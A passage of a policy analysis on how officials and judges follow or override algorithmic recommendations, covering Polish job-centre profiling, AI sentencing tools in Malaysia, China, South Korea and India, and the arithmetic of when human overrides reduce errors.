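Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), cite ministry figures for the first six months, when staff accepted 99.4 per cent of the proposed profiles. The figures also show that 51.7 per cent of clerks did not change any profiles, and in 32 per cent of job centres nobody did. Overrides probably became more common later, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, still put them below 4 per cent.

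The tool's accuracy probably doesn't explain why staff agreed with it so often. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the ministry had adjusted the formula's points until the profiles came out in proportions chosen in advance, at first about 60 per cent in profile II and 20 per cent in each of the others. The ministry had not based the formula on any analysis of what unemployed people needed or how likely they were to find work. Some of the data were also unreliable.

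Nobody can recalculate a correct profile the way researchers recalculated Allegheny's scores, because the formula did not measure anything an outsider could check. The nearest substitute is a 2019 survey in which one randomly chosen employee in each of 190 job centres was asked what they did when a profile seemed wrong.

| How often staff changed a profile they thought was wrong | Share of staff |
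|---|---|
| Always | 18% |
| Mostly | 40% |
| About half the time | 9% |
| Mostly not | 24% |
| Never | 9% |

A third of the staff therefore usually or always left a profile unchanged when they believed it was wrong. They were not acting on mistakes they had noticed, so training them to be more sceptical of the software would not have been enough.

The survey also suggests that staff rarely doubted the tool. If "mostly" means three times in four and "mostly not" means one in four, staff changed roughly 60 per cent of the profiles they thought were wrong. Since they overrode fewer than 4 per cent of all profiles, they would have thought the tool was wrong on fewer than 7 per cent. This estimate is rough because it relies on people's accounts of their own behaviour and assumes all staff were equally busy.

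But the recorded overrides understate the staff's influence. Some clerks changed the answers to get the profile they wanted. HIIG describes many clerks who let the computer decide, others who treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and others who adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. A clerk who changes an answer and then accepts the new profile appears in the data as having followed the recommendation. Federal prosecutors and defence lawyers do much the same when they agree to leave a gun out of the facts and the judge then sentences within the range.

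### Authority and time in the Polish job centres

Clerks had a weak legal basis for disagreeing with the software. According to Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Postanowienie z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r* (2018), an order of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, the law did not specify whether staff could correct the computer's result. Only the staff manual allowed corrections. The Tribunal thought a question this important should be settled in statute.

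Unemployed people were in an even weaker position. The law gave them no separate appeal against a profile and removed anyone who refused profiling from the unemployment register. The Tribunal accepted the lack of a separate appeal as constitutional. The ministry kept the scoring rules secret until a campaign group, the Panoptykon Foundation, won access in court. That secrecy made it hard for someone in profile III to show a clerk which answer had put him there.

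Clerks were probably short of time as well. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues learned unofficially that the ministry had introduced profiling partly to cope with a shortage of staff and money for programmes. The lack of money may also have discouraged overrides. Moving someone from profile III to profile II let him apply for more programmes, but the job centre could not necessarily pay for a place.

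On the same day as its order, the Tribunal struck down the provision that let the minister, rather than parliament, specify what personal data the tool could use. The government withdrew profiling in 2019, though not because of the tool's low override rate.

### RisCanvi in Catalonia

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* lists Spain among the countries that use automated systems to support decisions in the justice system. One such system, RisCanvi, assesses the risk that prisoners in Catalonia pose. Staff there reportedly override it very rarely.

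That rate is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than Poland's figures, which come with an analysis of the formula and a survey of what staff did when they disagreed. If a high score helps keep a prisoner inside, he has no chance to show that it was wrong. Researchers could avoid this problem by recalculating a sample of scores from the original files and checking whether staff overrode the miscalculated ones more often.

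### Conditions that may encourage rubber-stamping

US judges override risk tools far more often, for example in 18 per cent of the mid-Atlantic bail cases. Research on why people follow automated advice has concentrated on the limits of human attention. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that this research neglects the setting where staff work, and identifies four kinds of influence on the Polish clerks: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Several such influences differ between the job centres and American courts.

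| Condition | Polish job centres | US courts | Evidence that it affects overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Shortage of staff | Varies by court | Studies of other tasks |
| Public accountability | Clerks work out of public view | Judges usually rule in open court | Research outside courts |
| Opposing sides | No separate appeal against a profile | Lawyers can argue against a recommendation | Indirect, from sentencing data |
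| Legal authority | A staff manual | Statutes and court decisions | Conjecture |
| Visible scoring | Secret formula | Published guidelines and many simple checklists | Conjecture |
| Work needed to override | Detailed justification | Often written reasons | Mixed |

The evidence is best for time pressure. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely too much on automated advice. The staff shortage in Polish job centres fits that finding, but nobody has compared busy and quiet centres to see whether clerks in the busy ones changed fewer profiles.

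In some studies, people who had to answer for their decisions were less likely to follow bad automated advice. This could help explain why judges, who are publicly visible and in some states elected, override recommendations more often than clerks do. But accountability may also make officials more likely to follow recommendations. Judges in Kentucky may have followed recommendations for lenient bail because doing so protected them from blame. The effect may depend on whether the public would blame an official more for following the tool or for overriding it.

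Lawyers probably make judges less likely to follow a mistaken recommendation. Prosecutors request or accept many of the sentences below the federal and Minnesota ranges, and defence lawyers have a strong incentive to point out a calculation that is too high. An unemployed person usually had no one to point out mistakes for him. But studies of sentencing do not isolate the lawyers' effect, and in Maryland some mistakes affected sentences even when both sides had lawyers.

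Requiring a justification can't by itself explain Poland's low override rate. Virginia's judges must give written reasons for leaving the guideline range, and they still leave it in nearly a fifth of cases. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to close cases labelled mandatory, arguably a greater obstacle, yet they closed a third of them. Having to write a justification might still deter a clerk who has little time and doubts that the override will achieve anything.

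Access to other information is not enough either. The Polish clerks spoke to the unemployed person and typed in the answers themselves, so they often had information that the software lacked. But whereas the Allegheny call workers could ask whether a child was in danger, the clerks had no clear event to predict. They were choosing among categories that the ministry had invented, so they had no independent standard for deciding whether someone belonged in profile II or profile III.

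Whether people trust algorithms too much or too little may depend on the kind of task. Researchers have mostly found excessive trust in automation in tasks where people could in principle check the answer, such as reading cockpit instruments or diagnosing illness. They have mostly found reluctance to use algorithms, even more accurate ones, in forecasts of sales or human behaviour. Bail decisions involve forecasting human behaviour, which may be one reason judges override recommendations so often. But the studies also differ in who took part and how much of the work the machine did, so the kind of task may not be the cause.

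Polish job centres had decided whom to help before profiling began, but that experience did not prevent the result there. Experience without the tool may still be necessary for catching mistakes, as De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect it was in Allegheny. They ask whether workers who start after a tool is introduced will do as well as those who learned to read the records without it. Fewer users will have that experience as a tool remains in use.

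## AI sentencing recommendations in Malaysia, China and South Korea

Since February 2020, software in some Malaysian courts has proposed the sentence itself, whereas Poland's software sorted people into categories and American risk tools forecast how they would behave. The Malaysian software bases its recommendations on past sentences, so no commission has to write a rule first. Chinese courts also use software that proposes sentencing ranges, and South Korea plans its own AI sentencing system.

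### The tool in Sabah and Sarawak

The Malaysian judiciary developed the tool with Sarawak Information Systems for courts in Sabah and Sarawak, two states on Borneo. The aim was to make sentences consistent, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Courts go high-tech with AI to ensure consistency in sentencing* (2020). At first the tool covered only drug possession and rape, The Star (2020) reported.

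A magistrate enters facts about the case, and the software recommends a sentence based on what courts gave in comparable cases. GovInsider's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing* lists the inputs as employment, age, marital status, nationality, gender and past acquittals. Past acquittals are an odd choice, since an acquittal means a court did not find the person guilty. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Malaysia* (2026), a survey of AI in the country's criminal courts, lists the offender's criminal record and the quantity of drugs among the inputs of a later version.

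The developer removed race from the algorithm. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy think tank, welcomed such precautions but warned that they did not make the system perfect. It also thought the training data, which covered only 2014 to 2019, was somewhat limited, according to BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia* (2022).

### How Malaysian judges used the recommendations

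In one of the first cases, a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah, sentenced a man named Denis for possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The tool recommended 10 months in prison, but the magistrate gave him 12 to send "a clear message to the offenders out there". That reason would apply to almost any drug case. SoyaCincau (2020) reported that the magistrate followed the tool's recommendation of 9 months for another defendant the same day.

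Denis's lawyer, Hamid Ismail, argued that using the tool violated Article 5(1) of Malaysia's constitution, which allows the state to take away a person's liberty only in accordance with law, and Article 8(1), which guarantees equality before the law. The magistrate used the tool anyway and left the question to the High Court. On appeal, the High Court reduced the sentence without explaining why. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports no ruling on the constitutional question in its account of the cases up to July 2026.

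The Khazanah Research Institute analysed cases from the two states and found that judges had followed the recommendation in a third of them. Virginia's rate is 81 per cent, but its guidelines recommend a range, while the tool recommended a single number of months in the Kota Kinabalu cases. In Minnesota, only 28 per cent of people sent to prison got exactly the recommended number. If the institute counted only exact matches, Malaysian judges may have followed their tool about as often as Minnesota's judges impose the exact number recommended.

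In July 2021 the courts began to introduce a version of the tool in Peninsular Malaysia, where most of the population lives. This version recommends a range of sentences. In a Kuala Lumpur assault case that year, it recommended a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit, and the magistrate imposed 1,800. In 2025 the High Court in Sandakan upheld a 10-month sentence for possessing 0.07 grams of methamphetamine. The sentence matched the tool's recommendation, which the defendant had argued was excessive. The judge replied that the magistrate had applied the right sentencing principles, without settling whether the tool's recommendation was a good one.

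The Star's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022) reported that the authorities aimed to finish a nationwide trial in April 2022. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice still listed the tools as in use nationwide in July 2026. Malaysia had no AI-specific rules for criminal proceedings and no mandatory training for judges who use the tools. Officials call the AI's recommendation a "non-binding guideline". Virginia's sentencing guidelines are also advisory, but judges there must explain in writing why they depart from the range, and anyone can read how the state calculates the range.

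### China's searches for similar cases

Chinese courts pursue consistency partly through software that finds earlier judgments with similar facts and shows them to the judge. The software can also warn when a decision deviates from those cases. If similar thefts usually led to 12 to 18 months in prison, for example, a sentence of 6 months could trigger a warning. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) describe a national programme, the Same Type Case Reference system, and attribute the wide adoption of such tools partly to the government's ambitions in AI and its wish to strengthen the courts' legitimacy.

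Other tools propose the punishment directly. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, courts use the 206 System and similar platforms to check evidence and propose sentencing ranges, while the Xiao Baogong platform recommends sentences to prosecutors.

The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) set China's national policy. Article 5 bars AI from deciding any case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. AI results are for reference only, and the person who makes the decision is accountable for it. Judges may decline to use the software or stop using it at any point.

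The document does not require judges to explain why a sentence deviates from similar cases, though the court's separate rules on similar cases may impose their own duties. But Article 10 lists deviation warnings under court management, next to tools for detecting irregularities and preventing corruption, and Article 5 allows supervisors as well as judges to consult AI results. A judge may therefore be free to ignore a warning and still worry about who else will see it. American judges who depart from a guideline may worry about an appeal, but the appeal court has to give its reasons in public, whereas a supervisor's disapproval could influence a judge without leaving a public record.

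Most claims about what these systems achieve come from the courts themselves. Chen, in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, reported in 2022 that, according to the Supreme People's Court, AI had a role in every verdict and had cut judges' workload by more than a third. Even if that figure is right, it measures time saved, and judges could save time by reading less of the file. A Chinese law professor quoted in the same article warned that technology companies could erode judges' power, but this too is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. Researchers could test whether the software's warnings make sentences more consistent by comparing judges in the same courthouse before and after the software arrived, as Anderson and colleagues did for the US guidelines.

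### Software that drafts the judgment

The 2022 policy also encourages courts to use AI to help write legal documents, and Ferrari and colleagues report that some Chinese courts use software to draft judgments. Language models make this drafting much easier. Caixin Global (2026) reported in March that the Supreme People's Court had drawn a "red line" on AI in courtrooms. Li Bin, a partner at a Beijing law firm, told Caixin that judges should read the details of a case themselves instead of relying only on AI summaries, and called for detailed guidelines.

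A draft judgment could influence a judge more than a recommended range does, because it comes with reasons. Under most sentencing guidelines, a judge can follow the range with little effort but must explain a departure from it. With a draft judgment, a judge who agrees can simply sign, while one who disagrees may have to change the sentence and rewrite the argument for it. Written reasons also stop being a useful sign that the judge has thought about the case, since software can write a fluent justification for almost any sentence.

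A court could safely test whether judges rubber-stamp bad drafts. It could give them closed cases with drafts that contain known mistakes, such as an ignored guilty plea, and count how many they correct. Adoption figures and workload savings don't show whether judges catch such mistakes.

### South Korea's roadmap

South Korea has made plans for sentencing software, but in late 2026 its judges were not yet receiving recommendations from it. In August 2025 an advisory panel to the judiciary recommended introducing AI gradually in criminal trials and sentencing. According to MLex's *AI may be used to support trial sentencing, South Korea panel advises* (2025), the panel's conditions were that the technology's fairness and reliability be verified first and that judges keep the final review. In December 2025 the Supreme Court adopted a staged Judicial AI Roadmap, which includes improving the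 sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending.

Oh and Choi (2026) reviewed South Korean research on predicting judgments and found that lawyers and engineers had worked almost entirely separately. No study had authors from both fields, and none of the legal studies evaluated a South Korean model. They recommend that courts start with simple models that let a lawyer follow how each fact is used, before deploying anything more complex. They also want researchers to predict guilt, the applicable provision and the sentence separately, because two people can get different sentences for similar conduct if prosecutors charge them under different provisions. A model that predicts only the sentence could hide that difference.

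The sentencing project belongs to the Sentencing Commission, which also writes the country's sentencing guidelines. The commission had 6.578 billion won for the project in 2026, but by the end of September it had spent none of it and had not chosen a contractor. These figures come from a lawmaker's office, as reported by 최 (2026) in *법원 AI 예산 108억원 편성하고도 집행 0원* ("Courts budget 10.8 billion won for AI and spend none").

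A separate tool that searches for legal materials is further along. The Supreme Court began a pilot in February, according to Financial News' *AI to Assist Judges"... Court Pilots AI Trial Support System* (2026). By November, a civil judge in Seoul was complaining that it often gave wrong results and was useful only for reference, according to Edaily's *엉뚱한 판례만 주르륵"…판사가 외면하는 '재판지원 AI'* (2026). One judge's complaint proves little about the tool's accuracy, but the later sentencing project may also depend on finding the right similar cases.

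Outside the courts, South Korea's Justice Ministry will test a system in 2027 that analyses sex offenders' locations, crimes and interview records to alert officials to the risk of a new offence, according to Seoul Shinmun's *법무부, ‘AI 재범예측’ 시스템 내년 시범 운영…보호관찰관 ‘임시조치’ 신설 추진도* (2026).

### India's draft rules

Draft rules in India would ban one of the tasks on South Korea's roadmap. The Supreme Court of India published its *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) for comment in June. The regulations would prohibit courts from using AI to score anyone's risk of reoffending or fleeing, or to assess whether someone should get bail, and no authority could relax the ban. They were still a draft on November 24, according to the Indian news outlet Jagran (2026).

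But the draft would allow AI to advise on sentences. A person would have to review the output, and the judge would have to evaluate the question independently. Any system that could affect someone's liberty would also have to be explainable, which the draft defines as giving an account of its reasoning, factors and weightings that a person without technical training can understand.

India's distinction between risk scores and sentencing advice has a moral basis, because a risk score can lead a court to lock someone up for something he has not done. But the draft would ban risk scores and permit sentencing advice, which is harder to check because researchers can't test it against later events.

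However, it might not permit a tool like Malaysia's. Regulation 16 bars courts from using AI for "dispute-outcome prediction". A model trained on past sentences predicts what a court would give, even if the result is labelled a recommendation. A calculator that applied a published guideline would not be making a prediction. The word "dispute" could refer only to civil cases, so the final regulations would need to specify whether the ban covers criminal sentences.

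Some Indian courts already have stricter rules. The Gujarat High Court's April 2026 policy bars AI from any part in bail or sentencing decisions, according to ThePrint's *Gujarat HC bars AI use in decision-making, judgment drafting* (2026). Scroll's *Gujarat HC bans use of artificial intelligence in judicial decision-making* adds that violations count as misconduct.

### Recommendations learned from past sentences

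The US and Virginia sentencing commissions also began with past sentences, but they then published their rules and changed the numbers they disagreed with, as the US commission did for white-collar crime. Training a model on past sentences skips that step and makes whatever judges used to do the standard.

Suppose judges have been giving employed drug users 9 months and unemployed ones 12 for the same crime. A commission that wanted to keep this difference would have to write down that unemployment adds three months and defend it in public. A model that takes employment as an input can learn the same penalty without anyone proposing it. If every judge follows the model, sentences become more consistent and the penalty applies to every unemployed defendant. Deleting the employment field may not remove the penalty, because other facts in the file may indicate who has a job.

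The defendant also has less information with which to challenge the recommendation. The tool recommended 10 months both for Denis, who had 0.01 grams of methamphetamine, and for the man in Sandakan, who had seven times as much. There may be a good reason, such as different criminal records or a rule that ignores such small amounts. A defence lawyer could look up the reason in a published grid, but with a learned model she would need access to the software and its data. A search for similar cases is better in this respect if it shows her the judgments, because she can argue that they differ from her client's case.

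Models that learn from past sentences can also be slow to change. Suppose a tool recommends 10 months, and judges come to think 6 months is right. Each year some follow the tool anyway and the rest give 6 months. The developer then resets the recommendation to that year's average.

| Share of judges who follow the tool | Average sentence in year 1 | Average sentence in year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 7.3 months | 6.0 months |
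| 80% | 9.2 months | 7.3 months |
| 99% | 10.0 months | 9.8 months |

If a third of judges follow the tool, its recommendations soon reflect judges' current views, but if nearly all follow it, the tool mostly learns from its own earlier recommendations. Training it only on cases from before its introduction would avoid this loop, but its recommendations would then keep repeating old practice. A sentencing commission can avoid both problems by changing a rule for every court at once, as the U.S. Sentencing Commission did for drug quantities in 2014.

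Courts can start using software that learns from past cases before a legislature agrees on a guideline. The software also gives judges information about their colleagues' sentencing that they otherwise lack, and it avoids some political pressure for longer sentences. But a court can get the same information without recommending the average past sentence. South Korea's Sentencing Commission, for instance, could use software to find patterns in past sentences, publish them, and decide after public debate which ones belong in its guidelines.

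## Where to place the handoff between algorithm and person

A handoff is the point where a decision passes between an algorithm and a person. The federal sentencing guidelines have two. The first comes after lawyers, probation officers and judges settle the facts, which the rules then turn into a sentencing range. The second comes when the judge takes that range and chooses a sentence. The argument over judges' discretion was mostly about the second handoff, although prosecutors gained their influence at the first.

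The adherence rates in this comparison measure different things, so small gaps between them mean little.

| Case | Strength | Adherence | Effect on disparity | Where discretion went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal guidelines, 1987–2005 | Binding, with exceptions | 64% (1999–2001) | Gap between judges fell from 17% to 11% of the average sentence | Prosecutors |
| US federal guidelines since 2005 | Advisory | 51.5% (2025) | Differences between judges about doubled by 2009; effect on race disputed | Partly back to judges |
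| Minnesota guidelines | Presumptive | 71.5% (2024) | Large differences between districts remain | Judges, often with the prosecutor's agreement |
| Virginia guidelines | Voluntary | 81.4% (2025) | Sentences probably became somewhat more alike | Judges, and lawyers who negotiate pleas |
| Virginia risk score | Recommendation | 44% of recommended defendants diverted | Jailing of the young rose relative to older defendants; no clear change by race | Stayed with judges |
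| Kentucky bail | Default | Lenient bail 30–40% more likely in marginal cases | Racial gap widened at the same risk score | Stayed with judges, who used it unevenly |
| Dane County bail | Recommendation | 75.5%, against 69.9% without the advice | No detectable effect on race | Stayed with judges |
| Polish job centres | Proposal that clerks could change | 99.4% at first, later above 96% | No estimate | The ministry, and clerks who chose the answers |
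| Malaysian courts | Recommendation | About a third | No estimate | Partly to the developer |

Making guidelines binding did not reliably make judges follow them more often. Virginia's judges follow voluntary guidelines more often than federal judges followed binding ones, partly because prosecutors obtained so many sentence reductions in federal cases. A tool can also reduce one disparity and leave another. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes research by Yi-Jen Ho in which AI recommendations led judges to treat men and women more equally, but racial bias persisted.

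### Four ways to use an algorithm's output

A designer can make the algorithm's output binding, with a list of exceptions. This suits questions that a published rule can settle from facts both sides can check, such as how many points an old conviction adds. Under the mandatory federal guidelines, judges had little say over which exceptions existed, but more than a third of federal sentences still fell outside the range. Donohue (2019) therefore overstates the problem in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?* by objecting that those guidelines removed human discretion entirely.

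Unlike a recommendation, a default takes effect unless someone changes it. The choice of default matters most when officials are busy. In bail cases, the court can also see its mistakes when the default is release, but not when it is detention.

The mildest option is to give people information, such as a forecast or a set of past cases, without recommending a decision. In Kentucky, Albright found that the recommendation changed bail decisions even where judges learned nothing new from the risk label. A designer who adds a recommendation to a forecast therefore needs to justify the recommendation separately.

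*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports experiments in which people checked whether statements were factually correct. People who saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning or its confidence tended to trust it too much. On statements the AI got wrong, they did worse than people without help. Less leading help reduced this problem, and showing two opposing AI judgments also seemed to reduce it, much as hearing opposing lawyers may help a judge.

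Giving judges information may change nothing, as in Pennsylvania, where judges learned almost nothing from the words "Additional Information". Donohue proposes a more useful system that shows judges what sentences their colleagues gave in similar cases and why. A judge would learn how unusual her sentence is, but could still find a colleague's reasons unconvincing.

### When overrides reduce errors

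Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 200 wrong, and people override 100 of the 1,000. If they choose at random, they will fix about 20 errors and create about 80, raising the total from 200 to about 260. If 70 of the overrides fix errors, the other 30 create new ones, and the total falls to 160.

More generally, suppose the algorithm makes E errors and people make N overrides, of which a share h hit real errors. The number of errors left is:

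E − hN + (1 − h)N = E + N(1 − 2h)

Overrides neither help nor harm when 1 − 2h is zero, which happens when h is one half. They help only if people are right in more than half of the cases they override.

Overrides must correct an error half the time to break even, however accurate the algorithm is, but a better algorithm makes this harder. If the algorithm makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases, a random override hits an error 20 per cent of the time, so people must find errors two and a half times as often as chance would. If it makes 20 errors, they must find them 25 times as often. Overriding 100 cases would then fix at most 20 errors and create at least 80, so the total would rise from 20 to at least 80.

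The break-even point changes if one error is worse than the other. Suppose a crime by a released defendant counts three times as much as an unnecessary detention. A judge who overrides a recommendation to detain then needs to be right more than three times in four, because when she is wrong, a released defendant commits a crime. If she overrides a recommendation to release, she needs to be right more than one time in four.

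When there are more than two options, a larger share of overrides must also fall on the algorithm's errors to break even, since a person can reject a wrong answer and pick another wrong one. If people who reject a wrong answer pick the right one only half the time, two-thirds of their overrides must be of wrong answers to break even.

Nobody can do this calculation for prison sentences, because nobody can count the errors. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. The researchers acknowledged that the correct sentence is unknown, so they used the judges' average as a benchmark. The models' sentences were closer to that average than the judges' were.

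They argue that the models must therefore be closer to any plausible correct sentence, but this doesn't follow. Suppose three judges give 40, 60 and 80 months, and a model always gives 70. The model is 10 months from the judges' average, while the judges are, on average, about 13 months from it. But if the right sentence is 40 months, the model misses by 30 months and the judges by an average of 20. The study is good evidence that the models were more consistent, which has some value in itself, but not that they were more accurate.

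### Which cases to send to a person

People can add most where they know a relevant fact that the algorithm lacks, but which facts are relevant depends on the decision. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The files varied in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had, while sympathy swayed the judges.

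Sympathy was legally irrelevant to that appeal, so the judges' response to it was noise. At sentencing, the law requires federal judges to consider the defendant's history and characteristics, and some of the same facts could be good reasons for leniency. A system that correctly ignored those facts on appeal would be wrong to ignore them at sentencing.

An algorithm can't flag a fact it doesn't have, so someone who knows the fact, usually the defendant or a lawyer, needs a way to send the case to a person. Algorithms can flag cases in which their confidence is low, and this does find errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions in its low-confidence group. But a tool's confidence about a defendant can be high because its data don't show that he broke both legs last week.

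A decision also needs human judgment when its aims conflict. A sentence may be meant to punish, deter, rehabilitate or protect the public, and a risk score is relevant mainly to protecting the public. Donohue fears that a precise-looking score will lead judges to favour that aim over the others, and calls this "philosophy anchoring". Virginia's judges resisted it to some extent by continuing to give young defendants shorter sentences despite their high scores.

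Yet youth raises the same conflict in thousands of cases. If each judge resolves it alone, the weight given to youth will depend on the judge, which was Frankel's original complaint. Rule writers should settle conflicts that recur and leave unusual ones to judges, who see the defendant. For example, a commission could decide roughly how much youth should reduce a sentence and let judges decide the cases that its rule fits badly.

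### Whether people should decide first

If a recommendation anchors people's judgment, asking them to record their own view before they see the recommendation might help. Federal law does roughly the opposite by requiring judges to begin with the guideline range.

Two experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* compared people who made a judgement before seeing an AI's rating with people who made it afterwards. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three fictional crimes and rated how likely each defendant was to be guilty. They also saw a rating presented as an AI's, which was wrong in the third case. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the rating, 66.2 per cent got it right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who judged it afterwards.

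But the advantage largely disappeared once the first group saw the wrong rating and could confirm or change it. Only 43.2 per cent then gave the right answer, compared with 34.2 per cent at the same step in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Few people in either group accepted the AI's answer outright. Many seem to have chosen "medium" instead. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave much the same result. About 30 per cent of each group got all three misleading cases right when they could see the AI's rating.

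The results suggest that recording a first view improves that view but does little to protect the final one, although the participants were not judges and nobody's liberty was at stake. The researchers propose that the person decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and a third party settle any disagreement. That would preserve the independent judgment but require more staff time.

Doctors, by contrast, did slightly better when they saw the AI's analysis first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 physicians diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent, those who saw it second scored 82 per cent, and physicians using only conventional resources scored 75 per cent. The trial was too small to detect a gap of 3 points reliably, but the AI-first group had a statistically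 significant lead of 8.9 points on the final diagnosis and next steps.

The AI in this trial was usually right, so the doctors' anchoring on it did less harm. The AI also anchored on the doctors. When it received a doctor's answers along with the case, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of cases, compared with 3 per cent when it went first. Instructing it to disregard the doctor's view did not fully prevent this. A court that wants two independent opinions must therefore keep the judge and the AI from seeing each other's views.

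The time available for each case also matters. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists moved towards an AI's estimate whether or not it was accurate, and moved further under time pressure. A clerk with five minutes per case may enter a guess as her own view, then replace it with the machine's answer.

Another way to limit anchoring is to ask people smaller questions without showing them the AI's answer. Sentencing guidelines do something like this when the judge decides whether the robber showed a gun and the table supplies the months. On the 122 low-confidence questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showing people the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but did not raise it significantly where the AI was wrong. People who answered smaller questions avoided this uneven pattern. However,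 they were 25.1 points less accurate than people who saw the AI's answers when the AI was right, and not significantly more accurate when it was wrong.

### Giving override powers only to some people

Angelova and colleagues found that about 10 per cent of bail judges outperformed the algorithm and that judges' performance persisted over time. A court could therefore let only judges with good records override it. In the earlier calculation, this would exclude judges whose overrides correct an error less than half the time.

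Small samples make such judges hard to identify. Suppose 62 judges, as many as in that study, each make 20 overrides by guessing, with an even chance of being right each time. On average, three or four of them will be right at least 14 times, or 70 per cent of the time, and look like experts. With 100 overrides each, almost certainly none of them would reach 70 per cent.

The judges in the study averaged about 110 overrides each over three and a half years. In slightly more than half of those, the judge detained someone who would otherwise have gone free, and the court couldn't check those decisions directly. A new version of the algorithm would also make the old records less useful, because its errors would be different.

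Giving only some judges the power to override the algorithm can also lead to unequal treatment. If two defendants have the same unrecorded reason for release but only one comes before a judge with that power, the other stays in jail. The court could avoid this by letting any judge refer a case to a colleague who has the power, but bail hearings are quick, and the defendant might have to wait in jail.

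The most serious objection for courts concerns judicial independence. Someone would have to decide which outcomes count as success and then take power from judges who scored badly. A government that disliked lenient judges could choose a measure that made them look incompetent. Judges might also protect their records by overriding only in easy cases. Giving judges private feedback on their past overrides would avoid most of these dangers, and nobody has shown that it would work less well.

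Call workers and job-centre clerks have no claim to independence comparable to a judge's, and their managers already decide who may approve what. Letting only some of them override the algorithm is therefore easier to defend, provided that outcomes can be observed and each person makes enough overrides to be assessed. This approach makes no sense for choosing prison sentences, because the court would have no score for deciding who should get that power.

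### The Council on Criminal Justice's framework

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) is a guide for American agencies deciding whether and how to use AI, written by a task force chaired by Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of Texas. The guide rules out systems that make decisions about liberty without the possibility of substantial human review, unless the agency can fix that problem. Any system that influences bail, sentencing or parole counts as a substantial risk. Agencies should generally avoid such a system if its benefits are small or uncertain, and otherwise adopt it only with extra safeguards, such as independent validation and a way for people to challenge decisions.

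The framework favours having the algorithm make recommendations. Operators should see the information behind each one, have clear authority to override it, and be trained about over-reliance. Meaningful oversight, as the framework defines it, also requires enough time, which the Polish clerks probably lacked. Agencies should run a pilot first and compare the results with their existing practice.

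Agencies should also publish how often operators override the system and why. This would make agencies more open, but one could report a reasonable-looking override rate even if its staff caught fewer than half of the system's errors. A pilot that included cases with known errors would help show how often staff catch them. In *Critical Case Studies* (2026), the task force applied the framework to three kinds of tool, including software that classifies state prisoners.

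The framework leaves open how agencies should prepare for AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of work.

### What much stronger AI would change

The case for letting judges override risk tools freely depends partly on how weak those tools are, since a judge who ignores weak advice gives up little. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which six pretrial tools were right 64 to 73 per cent of the time about which of two defendants misbehaved. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) puts the accuracy of COMPAS, a widely used commercial tool, at no more than about 65 per cent, roughly what people with no expertise achieve.

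If the algorithm's advice were much better, ignoring it would do more harm. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, and GPT-4 is now an old model. A *JAMA* article, summarised by epocrates in *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), raises the possibility that supervision by doctors sometimes lowers accuracy. For yes-or-no questions with outcomes that someone can check, human review of every case may stop being a safeguard. People would then do more good by reviewing only the cases where they have information the AI lacks.

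Stronger AI could also shrink that advantage. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that machine learning gains most from rich material such as text, audio and video, whereas courts' tools use a short list of facts. An AI that read the whole presentence report might detect much of what the better bail judges noticed. But it would still learn from arrests, because nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a better model will predict those arrests better, so both its measured accuracy and its bias will rise.

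Other lessons don't depend on accuracy. A prosecutor who leaves a gun out of the agreed facts will change the sentence however well an AI applies the rules. No forecast can determine how much weight a defendant's youth should have against public safety. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) notes that people perceive machine judging as less fair than human judging. That may be a reason to keep a person in charge even where the machine is more accurate, but it is a weak one if the person only signs off on the machine's decision.

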